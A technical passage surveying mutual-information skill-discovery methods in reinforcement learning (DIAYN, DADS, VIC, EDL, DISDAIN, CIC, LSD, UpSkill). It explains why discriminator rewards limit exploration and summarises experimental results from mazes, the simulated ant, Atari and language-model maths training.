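At k = 3σ, the true mutual information is about 2.3 nats and the bound is 0.9. At k = 10σ, the true value has doubled to about 4.6 nats, while the bound has risen only to 0.99. An agent rewarded with the true value would still gain a good deal by spreading its skills further, but an agent rewarded with the bound would gain almost nothing. In this example, the discriminator's fixed variance causes the difference.

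### Skills that leave a hallway

An experiment by Eysenbach and colleagues shows that the need to separate skills can make an agent travel. They tested whether scoring single states forces DIAYN to learn skills that never overlap. Their agent started in a narrow hallway that opened into a large room. The learned skills all took the agent down the hallway and then separated in the room.

Eysenbach and colleagues explain that the skills left the hallway to become distinguishable, since later rewards can make up for low ones on the way. In an invented example, an episode has 100 steps and reaching the room takes 20. If two skills are indistinguishable on the way and perfectly distinguishable afterwards, they earn an average of 0.8 bits per step. Staying in the hallway would be better only if they could earn a higher average there.

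Without DIAYN's random actions, the skills might have become distinguishable by stopping at different points along the hallway, just as the four skills in the corridor can stop in neighbouring cells. The random actions may have carried each skill back and forth through places where the others were, but Eysenbach and colleagues didn't run the experiment without them. The same amount of random movement interferes less in the room because the skills have space to stay apart. An ant's skills can also stay apart by using different joint angles, so they can become distinguishable without the ant leaving its starting point.

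## Why the discriminator pays little for unfamiliar states

Since the reward cannot exceed log N, an agent whose skills are already distinguishable has little to gain by travelling further. Travelling can also reduce its reward during training. The objective depends on the probability of each label given a state. The discriminator estimates this probability from the agent's past behaviour, so it has no examples from states the agent has never visited.

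Gregor and colleagues described in 2016 how the discriminator's reward discourages exploration. An agent that finds a new state should return to it, because the state might support another distinguishable skill. But the discriminator hasn't been trained on that state and will probably predict the wrong label, so the reward is low and the policy learns to avoid the state. In their experience, the algorithm separated skills well in familiar regions but seemed to fail to expand into new ones.

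### The reward in a state that no skill has visited

Campos and colleagues worked out the size of the effect for N equally likely labels. Write ρ(z|s) for the share of past visits to state s that took place under label z. They assumed that the discriminator has learned these shares perfectly, so that ordinary classification errors play no part. The reward from the reverse form is then

r = log ρ(z|s) + log N

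If only the current skill has visited a state, its share of the visits is 1 and the reward is log N. If no skill has visited the state, the share is undefined. Campos and colleagues assume that the discriminator then guesses uniformly, giving each label a probability of 1/N, so the reward is zero.

The forward form uses ρ(s|z), the probability that a skill visits a given state. Its reward is

r = log [ρ(s|z) / Σ ρ(s|zᵢ)] + log N

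where the sum runs over all N labels. In a state that only the current skill visits, the fraction is 1 and the reward is again log N. In an unvisited state, every probability is zero and the fraction becomes 0/0. Campos and colleagues handle this by adding a tiny number ε to each probability and letting it shrink towards zero. The fraction is then ε/(Nε), or 1/N, and the reward is zero, as in the reverse form.

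A discriminator could also have an extra class for "none of these skills". In an unfamiliar state, it would ideally put all its probability on that class and none on the true label. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the penalty would have no limit. The earlier methods had no such class, but a discriminator able to detect unfamiliar states would penalize them more if nothing else changed.

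With ten labels, a skill that stays in familiar, well-separated states for a 50-step episode receives a total reward of about 115 nats. If it spends the last ten steps in new states instead, it receives about 92.

Unfamiliar states carry no penalty at the very start of training, when the skills all behave alike and the reward is about zero in every state. The penalty appears once the discriminator can distinguish some skills, and by then those skills have formed among the states that nearly random actions reach. *Versatile Skill Control via Self-supervised Adversarial Imitation of Unlabeled Mixed Motions* (2022) points out another problem: when skills start out identical, similar movements carry different labels, so the discriminator can't reliably distinguish the skills and gives the policy no useful reward for diversifying.

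The penalty on a new state is temporary in principle. If one skill keeps returning there and the others don't, the discriminator learns the association and the reward rises to log N. However, the policy is also learning from the low rewards of the first visits, and may stop going there before the discriminator has learned the association. Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021) call this pessimistic exploration in *Learning More Skills through Optimistic Exploration*, and explain it through the variational lower bound. A skill that reaches a new state may already have raised the true mutual information, but the agent is rewarded only for the bound, which is loose wherever the discriminator is inaccurate.

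### What neural networks predict in new places

The zero reward in the derivation depends on the discriminator giving every skill equal probability in unfamiliar states. A lookup table with a separate entry for each state would do this if it started with equal probabilities. A neural network instead extends what it has learned to nearby states, as Campos and colleagues' plots of their trained agents show.

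One plot shows the discriminator's predictions across a whole maze for an agent trained with the reverse form. The discriminator had divided the maze into regions, one for each label, and these regions extended into areas the agent had never visited. A skill could therefore have moved into the unvisited part of its region without losing reward, but it would have gained nothing, because its reward was already at the maximum. In this case the ceiling on the reward explains the lack of travel better than a penalty on new states does.

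With the forward form, the highest reward for some skills lay in places the agent had never reached. Campos and colleagues attribute this to their model, which treats the states each skill visits as normally distributed. Suppose two skills on a line are centred at 0 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. At position 0, the skill centred there earns 0.22 nats. At −3, which is further from the other skill, it would earn 0.66, even if it had never been there. Some skills in the experiment were therefore rewarded for exploring, but they still didn't reach the places with the highest reward. Walls may have blocked them, since the agent couldn't see walls and had to discover them by collision.

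Extrapolation can also make the penalty larger than the derivation suggests, because a confident wrong guess produces a negative reward. Strouse and colleagues found that replacing negative rewards with zero generally helped.

The derivation therefore describes a discriminator that doesn't generalise at all. With a neural network, the reward for a new state may be lower than for a familiar one, about the same, or occasionally higher.

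### Ten skills in a maze

Campos and colleagues ran their experiments in two-dimensional mazes, where the agent observes its position and can move up to 0.95 units along each axis per step. They chose mazes over robots so that difficulties in learning to walk wouldn't obscure which skills the agent discovers. Each agent learned ten skills in episodes of 50 steps, and the published plots show 20 runs of each skill.

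Campos and colleagues compared one baseline for each form of the objective. The reverse-form baseline was close to DIAYN without its bonus for random actions, and the forward-form baseline was a simplified DADS. In a 10 × 10 maze whose rooms are joined by narrow openings, most skills from both baselines went to different parts of the first room. They also plotted 100 runs of each skill before training. The trained skills did not extend the area the untrained ones had reached, so training had only sorted the existing behaviour into distinguishable parts.

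In a second experiment, they trained agents in a corridor 12 units long, starting either in the middle or towards the left end. Agents could reach every part of the corridor from either position, so the same skills were available in both cases. But the baselines learned completely different skills depending on where they started, as we would expect if skills form around the states that random movement happens to reach.

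However, the maze results don't show whether the skills stay in the first room because of a penalty on new states or because of the ceiling on the reward. The first room has enough space for ten distinguishable skills, so even a perfect learner would gain little reward by leaving.

Later experiments showed the same failure in other mazes. In *Direct then Diffuse*, Kamienny, Tarbouriech and colleagues (2021) built a larger version of the bottleneck maze, 50 units on each side, and divided it into 100 squares. DIAYN with ten skills reached about 18 squares, while random actions reached about 29. Part of this gap may arise because the researchers switched off the trained policies' randomness when measuring coverage. *Efficient Skill Discovery via Regret-Aware Optimization* (2025) reports that DIAYN and DADS struggled to get past the first corner of its mazes.

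### Training the discriminator on random behaviour

As a remedy, Gregor and colleagues proposed dropping the separate labels and treating the agent's own actions as the choices to be inferred. A network predicts which action the agent took at each step from where the agent ended up. The correct answers are known for any run, even a random one, so the network can train on exploratory behaviour before the policy has learned any skills. This gives the policy a more sensible reward at the start.

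On a 25 × 25 grid with four rooms, the resulting agent crossed between rooms through narrow doors, and its end points covered the reachable area almost evenly. It achieved about 6 nats of mutual information, equivalent to some 400 distinguishable destinations. The change gave the network better training data, and it also raised the limit on mutual information, because sequences of actions provide far more possible labels than a list of ten or thirty.

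### DISDAIN's bonus for disagreement

Strouse and colleagues kept the ordinary labels and added an exploration bonus. They note that a discriminator can be unsure for two reasons. Several skills may really visit the same state (aleatoric uncertainty), which the policy should avoid, or the discriminator may have seen too few examples (epistemic uncertainty), which more visits would help correct. The ordinary reward is low in both cases.

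Their method, DISDAIN, trains several discriminators from different random starting weights. They learn from the same data, so they come to agree about familiar states, but they can disagree about new ones. For M discriminators q₁ to q_M, the bonus is

r_DISDAIN = H[(1/M) Σ qᵢ(Z|s)] − (1/M) Σ H[qᵢ(Z|s)]

This is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. It is never negative, because averaging can only raise entropy. Strouse and colleagues derive it as an estimate of how much the agent would learn about the discriminator's correct weights by seeing a state's label.

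The following example has two discriminators and two skills, A and B.

| Predictions | Entropy of the averaged prediction | Average of the two entropies | Bonus in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both give A 90 per cent | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Both give A 50 per cent | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One gives A 90 per cent, the other gives B 90 per cent | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

When both discriminators give each skill a probability of 50 per cent, the bonus is zero, as it should be for a state that the two skills share. But the bonus would also be zero in a new state if every discriminator gave the skills equal probabilities there, as in the derivation by Campos and colleagues. DISDAIN therefore relies on the discriminators making different predictions before they have any data.

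The agent receives the ordinary reward, calculated from the discriminators' averaged prediction, plus a weighted bonus. As the discriminators come to agree, the bonus shrinks to zero, leaving only the original objective.

Strouse and colleagues first tested this on Four Rooms, a grid of 104 cells. The agent started in the top left corner and had 20 steps, enough to reach all but one cell. The discriminators received only the final cell. There were 128 labels, more than the 103 reachable cells, so an agent could maximise the mutual information only by using every reachable cell as a destination. This makes Four Rooms a much better test of the training process than a maze with ten skills.

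The effective number of skills is 2 raised to the average reward in bits. Without a bonus, agents never got beyond 30 skills and barely left the first room. Thirty skills correspond to about 4.9 bits, while the 103 reachable cells would allow about 6.7. The agents were therefore at least 1.8 bits short of the maximum reward, so reaching that maximum cannot explain why they rarely went further.

With DISDAIN, agents explored all four rooms and learned roughly three times as many skills as without it, with about 90 in the best runs. These figures come from the best 10 of 20 runs for each method. Training several discriminators without rewarding the agent for their disagreement helped only slightly, so most of the gain came from that reward.

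A simpler bonus that did not use the discriminators worked about as well. It gave a reward of 1/√n for ending in a cell where the agent had already ended n times. The Four Rooms result is therefore good evidence that the agents needed more exploration, but weaker evidence that low rewards in new states held them back. Random movement rarely gets through a narrow door, so the agents could have stayed in the first room even with a perfect discriminator.

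### More skills on Atari, less help in mazes

The two kinds of bonus gave different results on Atari, a collection of 57 video games that the agent plays from the screen image. Counting visits is impractical with so many possible images, so Strouse and colleagues used random network distillation (RND), which rewards an agent for images on which one network fails to predict the output of another, fixed network. Each agent had 64 labels, and each skill lasted 20 steps.

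DISDAIN increased the effective number of skills in 52 of the 57 games. The gain was more than five skills in 18 games and more than ten in 6. RND increased the number in 28 games, about what chance would produce, and made results worse when its weight was large enough to compete with the ordinary reward. Strouse and colleagues suggest that RND suits tasks with a fixed reward, whereas the reward in skill discovery keeps changing as the discriminator learns.

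More skills did not always mean wider coverage. Strouse and colleagues compared how many positions the player's character visited in an episode across six games. DISDAIN clearly increased this number in two, *H.E.R.O.* and *Montezuma's Revenge*, while the methods performed similarly in the other four.

In *Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested DISDAIN against their own method, DISCO-DANCE, in point mazes and with the simulated ant. They divided each environment into 100 squares and averaged their results over ten runs.

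| Squares reached out of 100 | DIAYN | DISDAIN | DISCO-DANCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point in a bottleneck maze | 52.4 | 61.7 | 86.3 |
| Ant in an open area | 72.7 | 70.1 | 98.9 |
| Ant in a U-shaped maze | 46.8 | 45.8 | 68.3 |
| Ant in a Π-shaped maze | 22.5 | 22.9 | 39.0 |

DISDAIN helped somewhat in the point maze and made no clear difference for the ant. Kim and colleagues argue that the bonus runs out too soon. Once one skill has visited a new area often enough for the discriminators' predictions to agree, the other skills receive little or no bonus for going there, so they stay where they are. Too little training may also be a reason. Kim and colleagues say that DISDAIN's original grid-world experiments took billions of steps, and they blame short training for the weak results of exploration bonuses on the DeepMind Control suite, where they trained for 2 million steps.

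To find the skill that ends closest to unexplored territory, DISCO-DANCE takes random walks from the end of each skill and chooses the skill whose walks reach the most isolated point. This skill becomes the guide. Skills that the discriminator cannot yet identify then copy the guide's actions, and separate from one another once they reach the place where it ends. This gets them across areas where the ordinary reward is low.

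*Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (2025) proposes a separate bonus for each skill. When the states can be listed in a table, the bonus is roughly proportional to 1/(N(s,z) + κ), where N(s,z) is the number of times skill z has visited state s and κ is a constant. A skill can therefore still receive a bonus for a state it has rarely visited, even if other skills have visited that state often. CIC and related contrastive methods instead reward state entropy explicitly, according to *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026).

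### EDL chooses the states first

In the usual methods, the policy determines which states the discriminator sees, and the discriminator determines the policy's reward. Campos and colleagues break this loop with Explore, Discover and Learn (EDL), which fixes the distribution of states before training any skills.

1. The exploration stage collects states that the skills should cover, ideally spread evenly over the environment. They can come from an exploration policy, from recorded human behaviour, or from an oracle, a program that can pick any valid position in the maze directly.
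2. The discovery stage divides these states among the labels. A network called a VQ-VAE compresses each state into one of ten codes and then reconstructs the state from its code, so states that share a code tend to lie close together. Each code becomes a skill label.
3. The learning stage trains a policy to reach the states that go with each label. Its reward is log q(s|z), where q is the reconstruction model from the discovery stage.

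The reward no longer changes during policy training. With the normal distribution that Campos and colleagues used, it depends only on the straight-line distance to the centre of the skill's region. The policy therefore gets a higher reward for a state it has never visited than for a familiar one if the new state is closer to that centre, and the penalty on new states disappears.

In a 5 × 5 maze where both baselines failed to reach the right-hand side, EDL's skills spread over the whole area. EDL also achieved this without an oracle by exploring with State Marginal Matching (SMM), which rewards a policy for visiting states it has rarely seen. In the corridor, EDL learned nearly the same skills from both starting points.

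SMM failed to explore the bottleneck maze, so Campos and colleagues used an oracle for exploration there. Even then, the policy tended to get stuck, because the straight line to a goal often runs into a wall and the agent must first move away from the goal to get around it. They added Sibling Rivalry to help the policy escape. With both aids, EDL learned skills that reached the other rooms, but it relied on the oracle for exploration.

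In the larger bottleneck maze, Kamienny and colleagues also gave EDL an oracle that had already sampled the whole maze. EDL still reached only 27 squares with ten skills and 33 with fifty, compared with 29 for random actions, so the difficulty was probably in learning to reach the sampled squares. EDL did better in a U-shaped maze, where fifty skills reached 52 squares and random actions reached 23.

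UPSIDE, the paper's own method, reached 86 squares in the bottleneck maze. It learns short skills, each followed by a period of random movement, and then starts new skills where the existing ones end. Repeating this builds a tree of skills that gradually extends through the maze, so no single skill has to cross several rooms from the start.

Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce*, apply an approach much like EDL's to robot arms. They warn that adding a mutual-information reward to a task reward would discourage the robot from entering the new states it needs to succeed, because the discriminator cannot tell behaviours apart there. They therefore take the states from successful human demonstrations, sort them into three patterns, and train a policy to imitate each pattern before improving it with the task reward. This produced more varied movements than ordinary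 reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues didn't test the combined reward, so their results don't measure how much it discourages the robot from entering new states.

### Where EDL's coverage comes from

EDL maximises the same mutual information as the baselines, and Campos and colleagues take its success as evidence that the baselines fail because of how they estimate this objective. EDL's success proves that skills can cover a maze and also score highly on the objective, but another of their experiments suggests that the high score is not what makes the skills cover the maze.

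EDL was run twice in a tree-shaped maze, once with an oracle that sampled the whole maze and once with an oracle that sampled only the right-hand side. The skills covered the whole maze in the first run and only the right-hand side in the second. Both runs used ten labels, so mutual information could be at most log 10 in each. The difference in coverage came entirely from which states the researchers chose for the oracle to sample.

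In the forward form of mutual information, H(S) − H(S|Z), fixing the distribution of states makes H(S) a constant. Training the policy can then only make each skill more predictable by bringing it closer to its assigned region. If the oracle had sampled only the first room of the bottleneck maze, EDL would presumably have learned ten skills in that room, and they could have scored as well as skills spread over the whole maze.

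Four Rooms is different because it had more labels than reachable cells, so maximizing the objective required covering all of them. The agents failed to do so because of how they were trained. With ten labels, removing the penalty on new states would let an agent explore without losing reward, but the agent would still need another incentive to explore.

Perfect estimation doesn't guarantee exploration either. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) calculated the exact optima of DIAYN's objective, including its bonus for random actions, in an environment with five states. One action at the start reveals an unknown fact about how the environment works, and the other actions reveal nothing about it. Every optimal set of skills takes the revealing action at most half the time. The calculation doesn't involve a discriminator, so unfamiliar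 states carry no penalty. However, Viteri and colleagues measure exploration by what an agent finds out, and an agent could visit many states without finding out much.

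## How the discriminator's input and the number of skills affect the result

In EDL, the skills covered whichever states Campos and colleagues chose in advance. A designer can also influence the skills less directly, by choosing the discriminator's input and the number of skills it must distinguish.

### The x-y prior

DIAYN's discriminator normally receives the whole state, and on the simulated ant this led to static poses. Eysenbach and colleagues had already described an alternative, which is to give the discriminator only some function of the state, f(s). The reward becomes

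r = log q(z|f(s)) − log p(z)

For the ant, the discriminator's input f(s) can be the position of the ant's centre of mass. This choice improved DIAYN's results on a course of waypoints. Sharma and colleagues later named it the x-y prior.

It works because throwing away part of the state can never add information about the label:

I(f(S);Z) ≤ I(S;Z)

Suppose an ant has 16 skills, each holding a different pose at the same position. The full state gives 4 bits of information about the skill label, enough to identify it, but the position gives none, so these skills earn no reward if the discriminator sees only position. Limiting the input to position still doesn't reward distance itself, since 16 short walks can score as well as 16 long ones once the discriminator can tell them apart.

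The ant experiments fit this. Sharma and colleagues found that DIAYN needed the prior to learn competitive navigation skills. Even with the prior, the ant's paths varied widely under a single label, and a controller that chose among the skills could not steer the ant to a goal. The same kind of controller succeeded with DADS skills, which also used the prior. Park and colleagues got the ant to move across the floor with both DIAYN and DADS by using the prior and hiding the ant's position from its policy. With their own method, LSD, the ant travelled further without either change, and LSD covered more squares than every rival on both the ant and the humanoid.

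In Sharma and colleagues' plots, an ant trained with DADS still travels without the prior, which mainly makes its paths more consistent. In Park and colleagues' experiments, the ant holds static poses without the prior. The reason for the difference between the two papers' results is unclear, but the evidence that the prior is necessary is stronger for DIAYN than for DADS.

The prior requires someone to know beforehand which dimensions matter, and the agent then neglects the others. When LSD learned 16 skills from the ant's full state, five were ways of walking, six were rotations, three were poses and two were flips. A discriminator that received only the ant's position would have given little reward to most of the skills that weren't ways of walking. The usual measure of coverage counts the squares of floor the agent visits, so it too depends only on position. High coverage under the prior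 therefore shows that an agent can learn to travel when the discriminator receives only position, but it is much weaker evidence that the objective alone would lead to travel.

### Hiding the position from the policy

The x-y prior changes the discriminator's input, while hiding the position changes the policy's. Without the agent's position, the policy cannot learn to walk to a particular spot and stop there, so it tends to act the same way everywhere. Park and colleagues describe this as a built-in bias towards movement that doesn't depend on location.

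Another experiment used a point that can move up to one unit along each axis per step. The point's position is its entire state, so when the position is hidden, the policy receives only the skill label, and each skill makes the point drift steadily in one direction. After training in ten-step episodes, the point had 100 steps to reach a random goal. DIAYN used its discriminator to find the label that best matched the goal, then ran that skill.

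| Furthest goal along each axis | DIAYN, position visible | DIAYN, position hidden | LSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 units | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 40 units | 0.12 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| 80 units | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.92 |

The numbers are the share of goals reached. Hiding the position seems to help a great deal, but the version given its position also trained from random starting points, which Park and colleagues think made it worse. Neither version of DIAYN did well on distant goals. For goals up to 40 units away, the discriminator picked labels with an average length of about 3.8, compared with about 1.25 in training, and the policy had hardly ever trained with labels that long.

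### One discriminator for each variable

Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025), in *Focused Skill Discovery*, let a person choose the dimensions without giving up all the others. They assign each skill one target variable, such as the agent's position or whether it has picked up a tool, and train a separate discriminator on each variable. For DIAYN, the reward becomes

r = log dᵢ(z|sᵢ) − log p(z) − penalty

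where sᵢ is the target variable and dᵢ is its discriminator. The penalty grows with the changes that the skill has made to the other variables since it began.

They tested this in a grid of four rooms containing four tools, with eight skills for position and two for each tool. To measure coverage, they ran every sequence of skills of a given length and counted the distinct final states. They combined the results for different lengths into one score. Targeting raised this score from 0.62 to 1.69 for DIAYN, from 0.35 to 1.86 for VIC and from 0.61 to 1.84 for LSD. Since LSD doesn't maximise mutual information, the gain is not specific to that objective. Much of the gain probably comes from combining skills, because an agent with a separate skill for each tool can collect all four by running the skills in turn.

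The penalty seems to matter less for coverage. An earlier method, DUSDi, also gives skills target variables, but it penalizes effects on other variables only when they help predict a skill's label. If every skill for moving a robot's gripper knocks over the same cup of coffee, the spill doesn't help predict the label, so DUSDi imposes no penalty. DUSDi still covered the four rooms about as well. The explicit penalty helped in tasks where side effects mattered, such as collecting food without trampling plants.

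All of this depends on having sensible variables. Colaço Carr and colleagues used small gridworlds whose designers had already made position and tools separate variables. With a simulated ant, a skill that targeted one knee joint could earn its full reward by bending that knee and then standing still.

### Final states, transitions and whole trajectories

The designer also decides how much of an episode the discriminator receives at once. Under DIAYN, skills lose reward if they share a route before parting. VIC avoids this because its discriminator receives only the starting and final states. But skills that end one step apart can earn as much reward as skills that end far apart, so VIC still doesn't give skills a reason to travel.

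VIC's reward also comes only once per episode, which makes learning harder. Eysenbach and colleagues thought DIAYN's reward at every step partly explained why it worked in more complex environments. In the four rooms without target variables, VIC scored 0.35 and DIAYN 0.62, which is consistent with that explanation. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the discriminator's input, because VIC also changed how often it sampled each skill.

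DADS uses transitions, maximising I(S′;Z|S), where S′ is the next state. In theory this should rule out static poses, because once each skill holds its own pose, the current state already identifies the skill Z and the next state adds no information about it.

The reward that DADS actually uses is an approximation:

r = log q(s′|s,z) − log [(1/L) Σ q(s′|s,zᵢ)]

Here q is a learned model that predicts the next state, and z₁ to z_L are randomly drawn skill labels. Many of these labels belong to skills that never visit the current pose. If the model predicts that those skills would leave that pose, staying still is distinctive and earns a reward. This may be how DADS learned static poses in Park and colleagues' experiments.

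In *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms*, Achiam, Edwards and colleagues (2018) introduced VALOR, which gives its discriminator the complete trajectory. They call the discriminator a decoder, by analogy with an autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a code and then reconstructs it. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022) explains that the policy and the environment together encode the label as a trajectory, and the decoder has to recover the label from that trajectory. Like DIAYN, VALOR draws each label uniformly and keeps it for the whole episode.

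A trajectory also records the order of positions. Two skills that run around the same circuit in opposite directions pass through the same positions, so a discriminator can distinguish them by their trajectories but not by single positions. VALOR can therefore reward some movements that a discriminator of single positions would miss. However, its objective does not favor these movements, because a trajectory in which the ant holds one pose throughout identifies its label equally well.

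*Unsupervised Skill Discovery with Bottleneck Option Learning* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2021) compares all three approaches on the ant. Its method, IBOL, first trains a low-level controller, called a linearizer, that makes varied states easier to reach. DIAYN, VALOR and DADS all learned far more diverse skills on top of this controller than without it, even though their discriminators received different inputs. This supports Park and colleagues' view that training settles on whichever differences are easiest to produce.

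### When more skills need more room

More skills raise the maximum mutual information, but whether they make an agent travel depends on the discriminator's input. Suppose the discriminator receives only the position, and each skill's end point is scattered over about one square metre. Sixteen distinguishable skills then need a square about 4 metres wide, and 4,096 skills, 256 times as many, need one about 64 metres wide. If the discriminator also receives eight joint angles that can vary independently, the robot only has to double the range of each angle to make room for 256 times as many poses.

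A larger set of skills generally helped when the discriminator's input was limited to position, but it did not prevent static poses when the input was the full state. In Eysenbach and colleagues' box, where the state is the position, a controller that picked one skill to reach a goal did better when it had more skills to choose from. Sharma and colleagues, using the x-y prior on the ant, got more varied paths when they drew labels from a continuous plane than from a list of 20. When Park and colleagues gave the discriminator the ant's full state, labels with five dimensions still produced static poses, as labels with two did.

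Having many skills is also useful because it provides more behaviours for later tasks. Eysenbach and colleagues took 600 trajectories from separately trained agents and imitated each trajectory with the skill most likely to have produced it, according to the discriminator. Agents with 50 skills matched the trajectories more closely than agents with five.

Learning many labels at once can be difficult, so Achiam and colleagues started with a few and added more whenever the decoder recognised the current ones well. This made training more stable for VALOR and for earlier methods, and one agent could learn many more behaviours than with a fixed set.

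### CIC's contrastive discriminator and entropy bonus

In *Contrastive Intrinsic Control for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Laskin, Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary discriminators support too few skills to force the agent into varied behaviour. To keep the discriminator accurate, earlier methods used small label spaces, such as 128 separate labels for DIAYN, or continuous labels with five dimensions for DADS and ten for APS. Even a one-dimensional continuous label has infinitely many possible values, so the claim is about how many values the discriminator can tell apart. If the agent has more behaviours than that, a single skill stands for several of them.

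CIC uses labels made of 64 numbers between 0 and 1. One network turns a transition τ = (s, s′) into a vector, and another does the same for the label z. Their match, f(τ, z), is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors divided by a constant called the temperature. Given a batch of N transitions, training maximises

f(τᵢ, zᵢ) − log [(1/N) Σⱼ exp f(τⱼ, zᵢ)]

The discriminator's score is high when a label matches its own transition better than it matches the others in the batch. The discriminator therefore doesn't need a separate output for every label. The score still cannot exceed log N, but N is now the batch size. With 1,000 transitions, the limit is about 6.9 nats.

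CIC's other component is an exploration bonus that estimates the entropy of the transitions. CIC compares the vectors that the network produces for transitions, finds the current transition's nearest neighbours among earlier ones, and averages the logarithms of the distances to them. A transition unlike any the agent has made before gets a high bonus, whether or not the label can be inferred from it.

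In 2022, CIC had the best results on the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark, which uses a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm. Agents practised for 2 million steps without a task reward, then trained on one of 12 tasks for 100,000 steps. CIC scored 79 per cent higher than APS, the next best skill-discovery method, and 18 per cent higher than ProtoRL, the next best method of any kind. These scores measure how well an agent adapts to a task, not its coverage. A later comparison with METRA, a method that rewards distance, measured coverage directly.

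### More skills or the bonus?

Laskin and colleagues credit CIC's success partly to its larger space of skills. They varied the skill label from 4 to 128 dimensions and measured how well the skills did on tasks before any task training. The skills did best at 64 dimensions. Below ten dimensions, CIC seemed no better than methods like DIAYN. But every agent in this test also had the bonus.

An experiment on making the four-legged robot stand separates the effects of the contrastive discriminator and the bonus more clearly. The agent failed when the contrastive discriminator provided the reward without the bonus, so a discriminator built for many skills was not enough. It also failed with the bonus but no contrastive training. The experiment covers one task with three runs per version, and it measures only the reward for standing, so it cannot show whether the failed skills were static or moved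 the robot without making it stand.

The final version of CIC rewards the policy only with the bonus, not for producing recognisable skills. Laskin and colleagues tried adding various discriminator terms, but the bonus alone did best, with an average score of 0.80 on the walker and the four-legged robot, compared with 0.62 when they added the discriminator's own score. The discriminator still trains the vectors that the bonus uses to measure distance, and Laskin and colleagues suggest that it groups similar behaviours together, so that the bonus rewards new ones. More label dimensions may therefore help by improving this grouping. Because the policy's reward comes from the bonus, CIC's success is poor evidence that maximising mutual information produces movement once there are enough skills.

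The bonus also has a cost. Most of CIC's skills were chaotic, and Laskin and colleagues expected that they would break a real robot.

APS is an earlier hybrid with a similar bonus. Its discriminator measures how well learned state features align with the label, which must be a short continuous vector. In Park and colleagues' experiments, APS didn't learn to make the ant walk far without the x-y prior. They concluded that this kind of exploration signal wasn't enough to produce large, consistent movements. An entropy bonus can make an agent visit unusual states without making any one skill keep moving in one direction.

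### UpSkill's answers from language models

Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, applied a mutual-information reward to the answers of language models. People often let a model try a problem several times and need only one correct answer, so attempts that all fail in the same way are wasteful. UpSkill puts a strategy number z, usually from 1 to 5, in front of the question x and rewards answers that depend on it. For an answer with tokens (words or pieces of words) y₁, y₂ and so on, the reward is

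r = Σₜ [log p(yₜ|x, z, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − log (1/N) Σ p(yₜ|x, z′, y₁…yₜ₋₁)]

The inner sum runs over all N strategy numbers z′. The method needs no separate discriminator, because the model's own probabilities show how much more likely each token is under the current strategy. The signal depends on the exact wording of the whole answer, including the reasoning.

Shah and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 school mathematics problems and tested them on 500 others. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, first by a single attempt and then by at least one of five.

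| Model | Before training | Rewarded for correct answers only | Rewarded for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 53.4 / 86.0 | 58.5 / 89.8 | 64.7 / 93.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 77.0 / 90.4 | 84.2 / 93.2 | 78.0 / 94.0 |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen, 1.5B | 31.2 / 70.4 | 36.2 / 75.6 | 20.4 / 60.6 |

Qwen improved on both measures, so its gain over five attempts may come partly from better individual answers. Llama's single attempts were worse than with the correctness reward alone, but it solved more problems in five attempts, which suggests that its attempts complemented one another, though the advantage was only four problems out of 500. The smallest model got worse. Shah and colleagues included only the more successful runs, leaving out those in which accuracy collapsed or the mutual-information reward failed to rise. Only one of the four settings they tried for Llama remained.

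Trivial markers could satisfy the objective. If each strategy began with its own fixed word and then solved the problem in the same way, the answers would carry the maximum possible information about the strategy, log 5 ≈ 1.61 nats. UpSkill's reward can exceed this value because it weights the five strategies equally at every token, even after the opening word has revealed the strategy, so each further distinctive token can increase the reward. The reward in one Qwen run averaged 8.05 near the end of training, so the answers must have differed in more than an opening word, though possibly only in style.

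Shah and colleagues noticed that differences between tokens tended to reflect formatting or paraphrase. One Qwen model learned strategies that included answering in Spanish, Chinese and programming syntax. In a published example about laundry, two strategies use the same divisions and subtraction, but one writes out an equation. In some failed runs, the strategies became different kinds of gibberish.

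On a simpler puzzle, the mutual-information reward produced substantive differences between strategies. A small model had to combine two of three given digits with an arithmetic operator to make the third. When Shah and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, every strategy converged on the same behaviour, and both one attempt and five attempts solved 79.3 per cent of the puzzles. With the mutual-information reward, different strategies specialised in different operators. The success rate for a single attempt fell to 39.0 per cent, but five attempts together solved 89.7 per cent. Changing the operator is one of the few ways to make a three-token answer distinctive, whereas a long written solution can vary in many ways without changing the mathematics.

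Shah and colleagues also prove that higher mutual information guarantees a better chance of success over several attempts, assuming that strategies with different wording also differ in how often they succeed. Strategies that differ only in decorative markers would break this assumption. To reward differences in meaning instead, they tried measuring mutual information on a numerical summary of each answer's content, but this often made training unstable. Raising the number of strategies to 10 or 20 did not increase the number of problems solved over several attempts. They suggest that many of these problems can be solved in only one or two broad ways, so the extra strategies were redundant or unhelpful.

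## Objectives that reward distance as well as difference

A designer can reward distance directly instead of relying on the discriminator's input or the number of skills to make an agent travel. LSD, which Park and colleagues tested against DIAYN and DADS, does this by removing one term from VIC's objective and adding a constraint.

### From VIC's bound to LSD

When labels are points in space, VIC's objective is to make −½‖z − μ(s₀, s_T)‖² as large as possible, where μ is the label that the discriminator predicts from the first state s₀ and the last state s_T of an episode. Park and colleagues build this prediction from a single network φ, which turns a state into a point in a "latent space" with as many dimensions as the label:

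μ(s₀, s_T) = φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)

The label now describes a displacement in the latent space. Writing Δ for φ(s_T) − φ(s₀) and expanding the square gives

−½‖z − Δ‖² = Δ·z − ½‖Δ‖² − ½‖z‖²

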